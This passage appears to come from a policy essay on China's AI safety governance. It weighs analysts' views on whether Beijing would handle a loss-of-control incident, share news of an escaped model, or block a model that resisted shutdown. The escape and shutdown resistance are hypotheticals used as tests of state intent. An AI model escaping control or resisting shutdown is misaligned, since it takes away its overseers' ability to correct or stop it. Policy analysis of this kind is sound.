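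Regulating in steps suits a danger that grows slowly, but Wang also warned that neither government appears prepared for a loss-of-control incident. Lian Jye Su of Omdia is more confident about China because the state has central authority over infrastructure and business. That authority would help officials order a data centre to disconnect a model, but they would first have to learn about the problem, identify the right data centre and decide which agency should give the order. The 2025 emergency plan does not name that agency. A realistic exercise involving regulators, a developer and a cloud company would be evidence against Wang's pessimism, while a confused response to a real incident would be evidence against Su's view.

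In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, Chris McGuire argues that Beijing will not negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. CnAISDA gives this argument some support, since it lets China join discussions about testing without requiring its companies to undergo testing. Thorbecke recalls that crisis communication also failed in 2023, when Beijing declined a Pentagon call on a crisis line during the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon.

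Diplomacy is a less convincing explanation for the domestic work on agents, because the standard will impose costs on Chinese companies if it takes effect. The best evidence against McGuire would be China telling Washington that a Chinese model had escaped, early enough for the warning to be useful and despite some damage to the developer's reputation. His own proposal would make a Chinese refusal to talk harder to interpret, because Beijing might reject talks under maximum pressure even if it took the danger seriously.

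Other sceptics think the main motive is control at home. *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that the Party treats advanced AI as an instrument of political control, economic dominance and great-power competition. China Media Project says the Party's political goals limit what individual companies and scientists can do. *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026), from Human Rights in China (HRIC), cites research showing that political requirements have become more common in technical standards for generative AI. The enforcement record fits this view, since the clearest public penalties concern content.

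A party that wants political control also has reason to fear a system that nobody controls, so wanting political control does not rule out concern about escape. The two motives would lead to different decisions about a model that gave politically acceptable answers but resisted shutdown. Censorship would not explain a CAC decision to keep such a model off the market, and the sceptics would have a much stronger case if the CAC knew of the problem and approved the model anyway. The CAC would first need the test results, which companies do not yet have to provide.
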